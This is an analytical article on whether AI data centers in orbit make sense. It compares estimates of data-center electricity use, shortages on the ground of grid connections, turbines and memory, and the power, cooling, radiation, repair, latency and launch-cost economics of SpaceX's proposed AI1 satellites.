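Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. They expect 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The research firm Gartner (2026) has a lower figure for 2025 and a much higher one for 2030.

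Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about Son gives a third figure, 448 TWh, alongside a UN forecast that consumption will double by 2030. Both numbers match *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). The 448 TWh very probably came from Gartner (2025), which published the same number in an announcement that the UN report cites for AI's share of consumption. The UN report took its 2030 forecast from an earlier IEA study, so the doubling compares one organization's estimate with another's forecast.

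| Source | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 TWh | 980 TWh |
| Aczel and colleagues | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh |
| Spencer and Singh (IEA) | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

Most of the gap between Gartner's estimate of 448 TWh for 2025 and the IEA's 485 TWh already existed a year earlier. Gartner's figures imply about 387 TWh for 2024, against the IEA's 415 TWh. Growth rates explain only a little of the gap, because Gartner has consumption rising by 15.5% in 2025 and the IEA by 17%. Timing doesn't explain it either, since Gartner made its first estimate before 2025 was over but hardly changed it the following June. The two organizations probably count different facilities or assume that servers run at different loads. The IEA builds its estimate from server shipments, while Gartner doesn't describe its method in its announcements.

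Gartner and the IEA's disagreement about 2030 matters more. Gartner raised its forecast by more than a fifth in seven months. The IEA left its own almost unchanged despite booming investment, because Spencer and Singh expect shortages of equipment and chips to limit growth until then. Their forecast of 950 TWh for the year is an average of 108 GW, less than the 120 GW that Starmind's full million satellites would supply.

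### What builders are waiting for

The table gives the main shortages on the ground and the effect of moving to orbit. The figures are Spencer and Singh's.

| What is short | Size of the shortage | Would orbit avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Waits of 5–10 years in many places | Yes |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years for delivery | Yes |
| Transformers | 2–3 years for delivery | Yes |
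| Local consent | 20 US projects worth $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 | Yes, though satellites need licenses and have opponents of their own |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 | No |

Companies can build a data center in one or two years, so a five-year wait for a grid connection can determine where they build. Connections take so long partly because the grid operator has to study each project to work out which lines and substations it would need to upgrade. When many companies apply, all of them wait longer.

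In Texas, the queue of large customers, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's highest demand ever is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, and Spencer and Singh warn against reading the queue as a forecast. The same caution applies in Britain, where about 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. In Ireland, data centers used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, and Aczel and colleagues report that the grid operator has stopped approving new ones around Dublin until 2028.

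Gas turbines are the usual way to add power that runs day and night, and the factories that make them are fully booked. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company planned to produce 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW a year by 2028, so the backlog would take five or six years to clear. By November, its order book for all products stood at $197 billion (ServerNews, 2026, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*).

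AI is only partly to blame for the long waits for turbines. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's turbine orders in 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centers. Of the 54 GW that American buyers ordered, only about a tenth was clearly meant to power data centers directly. Spencer and Singh also describe a "scarcity mentality", in which companies order early because they fear longer waits, which makes the waits even longer.

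Land itself is not scarce, at least in the United States. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a slide presentation of the IEA's findings, shows that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction there are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. If land were scarce, more builders would presumably have moved to the desert. They need sites with power, fiber-optic cables and workers nearby, and such sites tend to be in populated areas.

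Neighbors object to data centers because of noise, higher electricity bills and water use. A Microsoft complex in the Netherlands used about 84 million liters of water in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed it since. Governments often support data centers, and by late 2025 at least 37 American states offered tax incentives for them.

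### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same number of gigabytes of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

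Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. That limit applies to servers on Earth and in orbit combined. Putting 1 GW into orbit would use about 4% of a year's maximum supply, leaving fewer chips for data centers on the ground.

Packaging, the last stage of chip production, also limited supply in 2025. The war in the Middle East has since put the supply of helium at risk, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot easily replace. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict damaged its plants.

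It is hard to say whether chips or power held back AI more in 2026. Gartner says that power availability now limits AI capacity, while Spencer and Singh describe memory as a binding limit on server production. Both can be right, because the memory shortage affects buyers everywhere, while the power shortage varies by location. One company may have a grid connection but be waiting for chips, while another has chips on order but no power to run them.

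### What orbit would and would not relieve

Any satellite that reaches orbit would avoid the power shortage completely and use no cooling water. The FCC approved Starmind in about ten months, much less than the usual wait for a large grid connection, though for now SpaceX can use only the lowest altitudes.

The satellites would add to the world's computing power only if a lack of electricity on Earth would otherwise leave their chips unused or unmade. If chips are the scarcest input, sending them to orbit just leaves fewer for data centers on the ground. SpaceX hopes to escape this limit with Terafab, the chip factory it plans with Tesla. But Terafab's chips would work on the ground too, so solving the chip shortage this way wouldn't be a reason to put data centers in orbit.

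Building in orbit also creates shortages, most seriously of rocket capacity. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeff Thornburg, who led development of SpaceX's Raptor engine and thinks the basic idea is sound. He expected mass production only after 2030, partly because Starship was still years from flying often enough. SpaceX would need fewer electricians and construction workers than a builder on the ground, but more aerospace engineers. People who can design reliable computers for space are probably harder to find.

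Money is also limited. Spencer and Singh estimate investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030 at $3.9 trillion, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Data centers in space are untested and would have to compete for the same investors.

Musk's best opportunity is that the memory shortage is likely to ease before the turbine shortage. New memory factories take about two years to open, so memory could become easier to buy from 2028, when SpaceX's prospectus says regular deployment will begin. Turbines ordered in 2026 would not arrive until around 2031. For a few years, companies may therefore have more chips than they can power, which would make data centers in orbit worth paying for.

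The opportunity for orbital data centers may not last. Siemens Energy plans to raise its turbine output from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW a year by 2028–2030, and Spencer and Singh expect the physical limits on data centers to loosen after 2030. But demand for AI could grow faster than the supply of power, which would prolong the opportunity.

### How builders get around the wait

The most popular way to avoid the grid queue is to build a private gas power station on site. The largest example so far is a project in Tennessee that used more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 while it waited for a grid connection. The description fits Colossus, the Memphis supercomputer owned by Musk's AI company. A builder that already has turbines can do this quickly, but one that has to order them joins the five-year queue for turbines. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is generally faster than a grid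 connection for large projects.

Private power stations also need a lot of spare equipment. A gas turbine is available 85% to 95% of the time, but a data center needs power more than 99.999% of the time, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Satellite images of 50 GW of planned projects showed that three-quarters had not begun construction by February 2026 and only about 5% were complete.

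Spencer and Singh still expect on-site gas to support 9 to 20 GW of data center demand by 2030, mostly in the United States, where it would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in capacity. This is a small part of what the industry wants, but SpaceX would need roughly 75,000 to 165,000 AI1 satellites to match it.

Batteries store power rather than generate it, so they cannot replace a grid connection, but they make other solutions work better. One AI training facility's load jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a gas turbine to follow. Batteries can respond almost instantly, and they can keep a site running through short periods when the grid is strained. Data centers had about 5 GW of long-duration batteries in 2025 and should have 20 to 25 GW by 2030.

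Technology companies buy a lot of solar and wind power, but mostly through contracts with distant plants that deliver over the grid. These contracts don't shorten a data center's wait for a grid connection, and new solar and wind plants also have to wait to connect. In Texas, 225 GW of wind and solar projects were waiting in January 2026.

Solar panels beside the data center avoid both queues, and a solar farm usually takes only a year or two to build, but it needs a lot of land. If SpaceX is right that a panel on the ground produces a fifth as much as one in orbit, a typical 1 GW site would need about 16 square kilometers of panels, plus space between the rows and enough batteries for the night. Finding that much land would be difficult near most cities but feasible in much of the American Southwest.

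Nuclear power is slower. Technology companies have signed agreements, many of them conditional, for 45 GW of small reactors, but the first is not expected to start until around 2030. The planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island could provide Microsoft with 835 MW sooner, in 2027.

In return for an earlier connection, a data center can offer to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because operators build them for the few hours of highest demand. Data centers also leave some of the capacity they reserve unused. In a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, large cloud companies' sites used 75% of their grid capacity on average, and smaller shared sites used 57%.

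This could be the fastest option at a large scale, since it relies mainly on existing power lines and power stations. Its speed depends on how quickly regulators and grid operators change their rules. The data center's operator also has to accept that some expensive chips will occasionally slow down or stop, unless batteries or generators can supply the missing power.

Companies can also build in other countries where power is easier to get. The Middle East has almost 10 GW of planned data centers and Southeast Asia more than 6 GW. A site with spare grid capacity could open within the normal one or two years, but most of the largest foreign projects are at a very early stage. If the local grid has no room, these projects need the same scarce turbines and transformers. Building abroad also brings political risks. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that data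 centers in conflict zones have already become targets.

These methods have kept construction going despite the continuing shortage. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in the 18 months before the IEA's report.

### Does Son's answer about price deal with waiting?

Son's 7% figure is a poor measure of how scarce electricity is. When memory ran short, its price rose tenfold, but grid operators generally allocate connections by queue instead of selling them to the highest bidder, so a shortage of connections mostly leads to longer waits.

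Waiting a year for power can cost more than paying extra for on-site gas. In the United States, on-site gas can cost 18 to 22 cents per kWh if the turbines are not very reliable. In Epoch AI's cost model, paying that much instead of 8.34 cents would raise the total cost of a 1 GW data center by 8% to 11%. The extra cost would be $3.4–4.9 billion over five years. Leaving 1 GW of chips idle for one year would waste $4.8–7.8 billion, based on the yearly hardware costs implied by Bernstein's and Liu's estimates.

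Musk is right that a company might sensibly pay more for computing in orbit if it could get it sooner, and Son's answer did not address this. But the value of getting computing sooner also gives companies a strong reason to pay for private power stations, batteries and flexible grid connections on the ground.

Spending more will not overcome the shortage of turbines, so the alternatives will not meet all of the demand before 2030. To profit from the unmet demand, SpaceX would have to put gigawatts of data center capacity into orbit before manufacturers and grid operators catch up. GE Vernova is already selling turbines for 2031.

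## Can computers be powered, cooled and repaired in orbit?

Physics allows a satellite to power and cool a rack of AI chips, but no company is known to have tried it at that scale. Besides launch, Son named two practical drawbacks, maintenance and delay, and maintenance is much more serious. Chatbot users would barely notice the delay, although training the largest models would need far faster links than satellites have today.

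### Power

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. A solar panel that converts 25% of it to electricity produces 340 watts per square meter. Supplying the 120 kW that SpaceX's AI1 uses on average for computing would take roughly 350 square meters of panels, and supplying 1 GW would take about 3 square kilometers.

Boon Ooi, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Goldman that generating 1 GW would take roughly one square kilometer of solar panels. That estimate is too low, because the panels would have to convert 73% of the sunlight into electricity, far more than any panel in use. Ooi was warning about the weight and launch cost of so many panels, so needing a larger area strengthens his point.

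A real satellite needs more panel area than this simple calculation gives, because panels weaken with age, wiring wastes some power, and the pumps and lasers use some. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for these losses in *Orbital Data Centers* and calculates 5,640 square meters for 1 MW of computing, or 5.6 square meters per kilowatt. AI1 has 5 per kilowatt, so its panels are about the right size.

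Josep Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, told Goldman that orbital data centers would also need large batteries, though that depends on the orbit. In an ordinary orbit at 550 km, a satellite can spend 36 of every 95 minutes in the Earth's shadow. Turyshev (2026) estimates in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* that batteries for a 35-minute shadow would weigh 4.9 to 9.7 tons per megawatt. On that estimate, AI1 would need 0.6 to 1.2 tons of batteries, a large part of its implied weight of about two tons.

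A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this problem. Turyshev treats the time in shadow as zero in his summary table, but his formula gives a small amount. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a dawn-dusk satellite at 600 km would still cross the shadow for about three months a year, for up to 20 minutes per orbit. That is only about 5% of its time over the year, but SpaceX would have to add a few hundred kilograms of batteries to the satellite or slow its computers down.

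### Heat

A data center on the ground passes its heat to air or water, which carries it away. A vacuum has nothing in it to carry heat, which is why a thermos flask has one between its walls. Unless it throws material overboard, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *P* is the heat lost in watts, *A* is the radiating surface in square meters, and *T* is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. For a radiator at 60 °C with an emissivity of 0.9:

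1. The temperature is 333 K, and 333⁴ is about 1.23 × 10¹⁰.
2. Multiplying by *σ* and 0.9 gives about 630 watts per square meter.
3. Getting rid of 120 kW therefore takes about 190 square meters of radiating surface.
4. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so 95 square meters of panel would be enough.

AI1's radiator covers 110 square meters. If both faces radiate, it could shed 120 kW at 48 °C under these ideal conditions. But sunlight and heat from the Earth also warm the radiator, and other parts of the satellite block some of its view of space.

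Turyshev allows for these effects and for heat from equipment other than the computers. On his assumptions, 120 kW of computing needs about 300 square meters of radiating surface at 77 °C. AI1 has 220 square meters, so its radiator would have to run at about 99 °C. That is hot for electronics, because the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a different kind of orbital data center, which would keep its electronics at about 80 °C.

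SpaceX could do better than Turyshev assumes, for instance by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun. SpaceX's design is plausible but may have little margin for error.

A hotter radiator can be smaller, because the heat it sheds rises with the fourth power of temperature. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital data center startup Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings* that a heat pump could take liquid from the chips at 60 °C and heat the radiator to 100 °C. Even a perfect heat pump would need about 14 kW to do this for a 120 kW computer. The radiating surface would shrink by about 55 square meters, but the satellite would need about 42 square meters of extra solar panels. This could still save weight, because Turyshev's radiators are heavier per square meter than his solar panels.

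Another approach is to avoid concentrating the heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels and using the back of each panel as the radiator. A flat, dark panel facing the Sun settles at about 58 °C, whether the sunlight heats it directly or powers a chip first. However, chips that need to exchange data quickly would be many meters apart.

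Critics and supporters have both exaggerated about cooling. Jornet told Goldman that in space "there's nothing that can take heat away". Space has no air or water to carry heat away, but satellites can still radiate it. Musk understated the problem in March, when he called the discussion a "bizarre debate about radiators" and pointed to SpaceX's 10,000 satellites (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). SpaceX knows how to cool a satellite, but Google researchers estimate that a recent Starlink model generates about 28 kW, less than a fifth of AI1's 150 kW.

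Weight is a bigger problem than heat itself. Turyshev expects an orbital data center to weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing, which would put a satellite like AI1 at 4 to 7 tons. SpaceX's figures imply about 2 tons, and Starcloud hopes for a similar weight per kilowatt, with 3 tons for 200 kW. The same Starlink model weighs 575 kg, or about 21 kg per kilowatt of solar power. To weigh about 2 tons, AI1 would have to get that down to 11 to 14 kg per kilowatt while also carrying a rack of servers and a much larger radiator.

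### Radiation

Radiation slowly wears chips out, and a single particle can flip a bit and produce a wrong result without warning.

The best public evidence comes from Google's study of a possible space data center, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). Google's researchers put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam while the chip ran AI software. They expect a satellite's chips to absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years behind thick shielding. The tested chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently even at 15,000.

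This safety margin depends on the shielding. Google assumed the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum. Turyshev gives a dose of about 5,000 rads over five years for a similar orbit with only a few millimeters of shielding, and at that rate the memory could start malfunctioning after about two years. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so SpaceX has to choose between a lighter satellite and longer-lasting chips. The dose is larger in higher orbits, and Turyshev's estimate rises to 12,000–20,000 rads at 1,200 km, a little above the highest altitude in SpaceX's license.

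Radiation causes wrong results more often than permanent damage. Google's chip made about one undetected error for every 17 rads, which would mean roughly nine a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip producing one answer a second would make about one error per three million answers, which they consider probably acceptable.

Johnston goes further and argues that a flipped bit hardly matters, because a chatbot's answers vary at random anyway. This argument is more convincing for a poem than for a calculation or computer code. Training is also more vulnerable, because an error can carry over into later steps. A training run on 10,000 such chips would have about ten undetected errors an hour.

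### Repair

On the ground, technicians can replace failed chips easily and cheaply by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this "obviously impracticable in space" and suggest launching spare chips from the start. Starcloud has a similar plan. Johnston expects no robotic repairs for at least the first few generations, and wants each satellite to last five or six years, about as long as its chips stay useful.

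The number of spares a satellite needs depends on how often its computers fail. Turyshev's paper on maintenance assumes for planning purposes that 12% of computer modules fail each year, but nobody has measured the rate for a large orbital data center. The table shows how much of a satellite's computing capacity would remain without repairs at that rate and at two lower ones.

| Modules failing each year | Still working after five years | Average over five years |
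|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% |
| 6% | 74% | 86% |
| 12% | 55% | 75% |

At the highest rate, SpaceX would have to launch a third more computing capacity to get the same average output. Data center owners on the ground also have to pay for chips that fail, so only part of this is a disadvantage of orbit. The added burden comes mostly from faults that a technician could have fixed cheaply. Turyshev expects about 70 unplanned failures a year per megawatt, only 24 of them in computer modules. The rest are in parts such as storage drives, data links, pumps and valves, any of which could leave expensive chips unusable.

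A satellite would have to handle some faults within seconds. Turyshev calculates that a 5 kW module that loses its coolant warms by about 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute. The satellite would have to cut the power automatically. AI1's spare pumping loops should help, as long as a leak in one does not drain the others.

Robots could do the repairs in theory. People on the ground have already used them to replace batteries and cameras on the outside of the International Space Station. But Turyshev estimates that a repairable data center would need about 400 operations per megawatt each year, most of them planned replacements of aging parts. At 1 GW, robots that succeeded 99% of the time would still leave about 4,000 operations unfinished each year.

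Replacing satellites may be better than repairing them, if SpaceX can make them as light as it says. Replacing every AI1 after five years would require launching about 3 tons per megawatt each year, while Turyshev's repairable design needs 5.3 to 9 tons of parts and supplies. If satellites weigh as much as Turyshev expects, replacing them would take 7 to 12 tons per megawatt each year, and repair would look more attractive.

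Son was therefore right to count maintenance as a cost of putting data centers in orbit, unless he meant that someone has to go up and do it.

### Delay and data links

Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel to a satellite 500 km up and back, or 6.7 milliseconds if the satellite is at 1,000 km. Those times apply only when the satellite is directly overhead, and satellites in dawn-dusk orbits often aren't. They stay above the line between day and night, so for a user on the equator at noon, the nearest one is a quarter of the way around the world. Relaying a request that far by laser and returning the answer would add about 73 milliseconds.

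Johnston promises latency of less than 50 milliseconds, the same as Starlink. That seems realistic for users near the satellites' path, but not for everyone if all the satellites are in dawn-dusk orbits.

Delay is the weakest of Son's objections. Even an extra tenth of a second would make little difference to a chatbot, which usually takes at least a few tenths of a second to start answering and often several seconds to finish. Jornet is right that fiber-optic cables on the ground are faster, but most users would not notice the difference.

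The amount of data matters more for some services. Turyshev considers a 1 MW data center with a 200-gigabit-per-second laser link to the ground. Clouds and the satellite's movement reduce the link's average to about 26 gigabits per second. He concludes that interactive services closely tied to users or storage on Earth are poor candidates for orbit.

Turyshev's conclusion seems too pessimistic for text. A satellite sending a million answers an hour, at 10 kilobytes each, would need only about 22 megabits per second, and Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second. The conclusion is a much better fit for services that constantly search large databases on the ground.

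Training the largest models is far harder because the chips must constantly exchange data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that satellites sharing this work would need links of about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times faster than Starlink's. Because laser light spreads out as it travels, they propose reaching that speed by flying the satellites close together. Their example cluster has 81 satellites within 1 km of its center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, they sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance.

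Johnston does not plan to compete for training work at first. He estimated that the largest training sites on Earth use about 300 MW, which would take 2,500 satellites the size of AI1, and he expects the sites to keep growing. He also predicts that training will eventually be less than 1% of all AI computing, which would favor his company because it sells inference.

| Work | Suited to orbit? | Main reason |
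|---|---|---|
| Analyzing images from other satellites | Very well | The data is already in space, and only the results have to come down |
| Simulations and video rendering | Well, if the files are small | Nobody needs the result at once |
| Chatbots and other text-based AI | Well | Answers are small, and users tolerate a short delay |
| Services that rely on large databases on Earth | Poorly | Too much data has to go up and down |
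| Training the largest models | Poorly for now | The chips need much faster links |

### What has flown so far

Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, on 2 November 2025. It carried an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centers, in a package about the size of a small refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The H100 was about 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor previously used in space. It ran Gemma, a Google language model. OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* says Starcloud was the first to train an AI model in orbit.

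Johnston later said that the H100 had not caused any restarts, but that the power supply and storage drives might need more attention. This is the company's own account of one chip, but it is encouraging evidence about how the chip copes with radiation.

The flight gave much less evidence about cooling. Starcloud surrounded the electronics with a material that absorbs heat as it melts, so the computer could not run continuously. The next satellite should be a better test because it has a large fold-out radiator. Johnston expected to launch it in 2026, but no report of the launch has been found. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). At about 8 kW, even the next satellite would have only a fifteenth of AI1's average computing power.

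Other companies have started with smaller computers. Kepler, which relays data for other satellites, began computing across ten of its own satellites in March 2026. Together they carry 40 Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, according to Sacra's *Starcloud compute at source*. These compact computers, of the kind used in robots, suit the work Kepler sells, which is processing data already in space.

China flew a group of computing satellites before Starcloud did. Adaspace and its partners launched 12 of them, connected by laser links, in May 2025. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists Adaspace among the groups pursuing orbital data centers, alongside SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Google. Google could launch its first test satellites in 2027, when SpaceX also hopes to fly the first AI1.

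## What would computing in orbit cost?

At the launch prices of December 2026, Son is right that sending computers into space costs more than it saves. Launching one two-ton AI1 satellite would cost almost $7 million at the list price of the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. To break even with the ground site and electricity it would replace, the satellite and its launch together could cost only about $1.7 million. If SpaceX gets Starship's launch price close to its target, launch would become a minor cost. Whether computing in orbit saves money would then depend on how cheaply SpaceX can build satellites and how long their computers keep working.

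### What a launch costs today

SpaceX charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch in 2026, up from $70 million in 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. The trade site New Space Economy gives the rocket's maximum load to low Earth orbit as 22 tons, so a full launch costs about $3,400 per kilogram.

That figure is too low for most real launches, because Falcon 9 lifts 22 tons only if SpaceX discards the whole rocket. Starlink launches are a better guide, since SpaceX recovers the booster. A load of 29 satellites at 575 kg each weighs about 17 tons, and at the list price it would cost $4,400 per kilogram. Customers who share a rocket can buy less capacity but pay more per kilogram, $7,000 according to New Space Economy.

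Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about Son cites a launch cost of $2,720 per kilogram, which he dates to 2018. According to New Space Economy, the figure comes from a NASA paper that divided the launch price at the time, $62 million, by a maximum load of 22.8 tons. The same method gives a result about a quarter higher today.

These are the prices customers pay. SpaceX would launch its own satellites, so its own cost per launch matters more for Starmind, but the company does not publish it. SpaceNexus, a site that compares launch costs, cites estimates of $15–20 million for one more flight of a used Falcon 9. With 17 tons on board, that is $900–1,200 per kilogram. Even at that rate, launching a two-ton AI1 would cost $1.8–2.4 million, more than the whole $1.7 million budget.

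| Per kilogram to low Earth orbit | Price to customers | Estimated cost to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | $3,400–4,400 | $900–1,200 |
| Falcon 9, shared | $7,000 | – |
| Starship, future launches | $600–900 | $460 without reuse, $60 if each part flies ten times |

The Starship price comes from a single contract. Voyager Technologies, which is developing a space station, disclosed in its annual report that it will pay $90 million for one launch. Okafor (2026) divides this by 150 tons to get $600 per kilogram. According to Tunguz, SpaceX's prospectus gives Starship a capacity of 100 tons when SpaceX recovers both stages. Dividing by 100 tons instead gives $900 per kilogram.

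Google's researchers estimated that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX $460 per kilogram if the rocket were not reused. They assumed a later version that carries 200 tons, so that comes to $92 million per launch. Voyager's price is almost the same. SpaceX may have set the price without counting on reuse, or it may expect to reuse the rocket and make a very large profit.

### How far Starship has got

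Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 of SpaceX's new V3 Starlink satellites. SpaceX cut the planned ten-hour mission short after an engine problem (Hill 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). According to the prospectus, Starship will carry 60 of these satellites, so this flight was less than half full.

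On the next flight, on 13 November, SpaceX hoped to recover both stages for the first time, catching them in midair with giant arms on the launch tower. It sent the booster into the sea instead for safety reasons, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026). The tower caught the upper stage the following day, after 22.5 hours in flight, as Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported.

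SpaceX had already caught boosters on three earlier flights, so it has now recovered both stages, but never from the same flight. No upper stage has flown twice. The next launch could come as early as 16 December, 33 days after the last one. That would be the shortest gap yet between Starship launches, according to Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*.

Starmind depends on reuse more than Starlink does. According to The Space Review, SpaceX told investors that Starlink would cost more without full reuse, but that AI satellites at scale need full reuse to be "economically compelling". Catching the upper stage was therefore important, but SpaceX still has to show that it can refly the same stage soon and without expensive repairs. Google's researchers assume that refurbishment will cost about 1% of the vehicle's value, as they estimate it does for Falcon 9.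 If it cost 15%, their cost estimate for a Starship whose parts fly 100 times would rise from $15 to $38 per kilogram.

SpaceX's targets are lower than any price it has offered. Zou and Burch report in *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* that SpaceX aims, according to the prospectus, to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which implies $185 or less. Other analysts cite a target of $100 per kilogram.

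Even if SpaceX reached the target for its own launches, it could still charge customers more. Launches for Starmind would also cost SpaceX somewhat more than they appear to, because it would give up $90 million in income each time it used a Starship flight it could have sold for that price. This matters most in the first few years, when flights will be scarce.

### The cost of one kilowatt

The yearly cost of one kilowatt of computing in orbit is roughly:

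*cost* = *f* × [*m*(*L* + *B*) + *C*]

Here *m* is the satellite's mass per kilowatt, *L* is the launch price per kilogram, and *B* is what each kilogram of satellite costs to build, including the solar panels, radiators and body. *C* is the price of the chips and other computing hardware. Multiplying by the capital recovery factor, *f*, turns the total into yearly payments. The calculation uses these values:

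- **Mass:** 17 kg per kilowatt if AI1 weighs two tons, or 40 kg, a typical value in Turyshev's engineering study.
- **Building:** $500 per kilogram. SpaceX has not published a figure, and this one is an assumption that favors orbit, since spacecraft usually cost far more.
- **Computing hardware:** $28,000 per kilowatt. Bernstein's 2025 figures imply about $3.4 million for one rack, here spread over AI1's average of 120 kW.
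- **Useful life:** a little over five years, as for servers in Epoch AI's model, which makes *f* 0.24.

For example, with a light satellite and a launch price of $500, launch and construction together cost 17 × ($500 + $500), or $17,000. The computing hardware brings the total to $45,000, and multiplying by 0.24 gives $10,800 a year. The same computing on the ground would cost about $10,200 a year, including $3,500 for the site and electricity.

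| Launch price per kilogram | Yearly cost per kW at 17 kg/kW | Yearly cost per kW at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $16,900 | $30,700 |
| $500 | $10,800 | $16,300 |
| $100 | $9,200 | $12,500 |
| On the ground | $10,200 | $10,200 |

Computing in orbit is cheaper than on the ground in only one of the six cases, which combines SpaceX's target launch price with its very light satellite. At $500 per kilogram, the light satellite costs 6% more than the ground, a difference well within the uncertainty of the inputs. The heavy satellite costs more than the ground at every launch price.

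By the same figures, a two-ton satellite can cost at most $850 per kilogram to build and launch before computing on the ground becomes cheaper. At 40 kg per kilowatt, AI1 would weigh 4.8 tons, and the limit would drop to about $350. If launch cost $100 per kilogram, SpaceX could spend up to $750 per kilogram on building the two-ton satellite but only $250 on the heavier one. Once launch is that cheap, making satellites cheaper and lighter matters much more than cutting launch prices further.

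Son's own comparison sets a stricter limit, because he counted only electricity as a saving. On that basis, the light satellite could cost at most about $180 per kilogram to build and launch. Even if launch cost $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build the solar panels, radiators and everything else for about $80 per kilogram, which is hardly realistic.

### Google's estimate

Google is studying orbital data centers through Project Suncatcher. In the project's November 2025 paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that launching solar power could cost roughly as much as a data center's electricity if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram.

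The paper bases its estimate on Starlink's 575 kg, 28 kW satellite and assumes a five-year life. At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of use. At a Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram, it would cost $14,700 per kilowatt for each year. The paper puts the price of power for American data centers at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year.

The $200 threshold slightly favors orbit. In Epoch AI's model, electricity for a typical American site costs about $590 per kilowatt a year, near the bottom of Google's range. Launch would have to cost about $145 per kilogram to match that. The paper also leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and a Starlink satellite doesn't carry a rack of AI chips or a radiator large enough to cool one. However, it doesn't count the money orbit would save by not needing a data center building. The researchers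 say the paper is not a full economic analysis.

Google's radiation test supports the five-year life in this comparison. It also suggests that, at the dose rate Google expects, radiation would crash the host computer's processor about once every three years and its memory slightly more often. Errors that the chip's own memory could not correct would occur three or four times a year. Restarting takes so little time that these interruptions should barely affect the cost of answering users' requests, though they would matter more in training.

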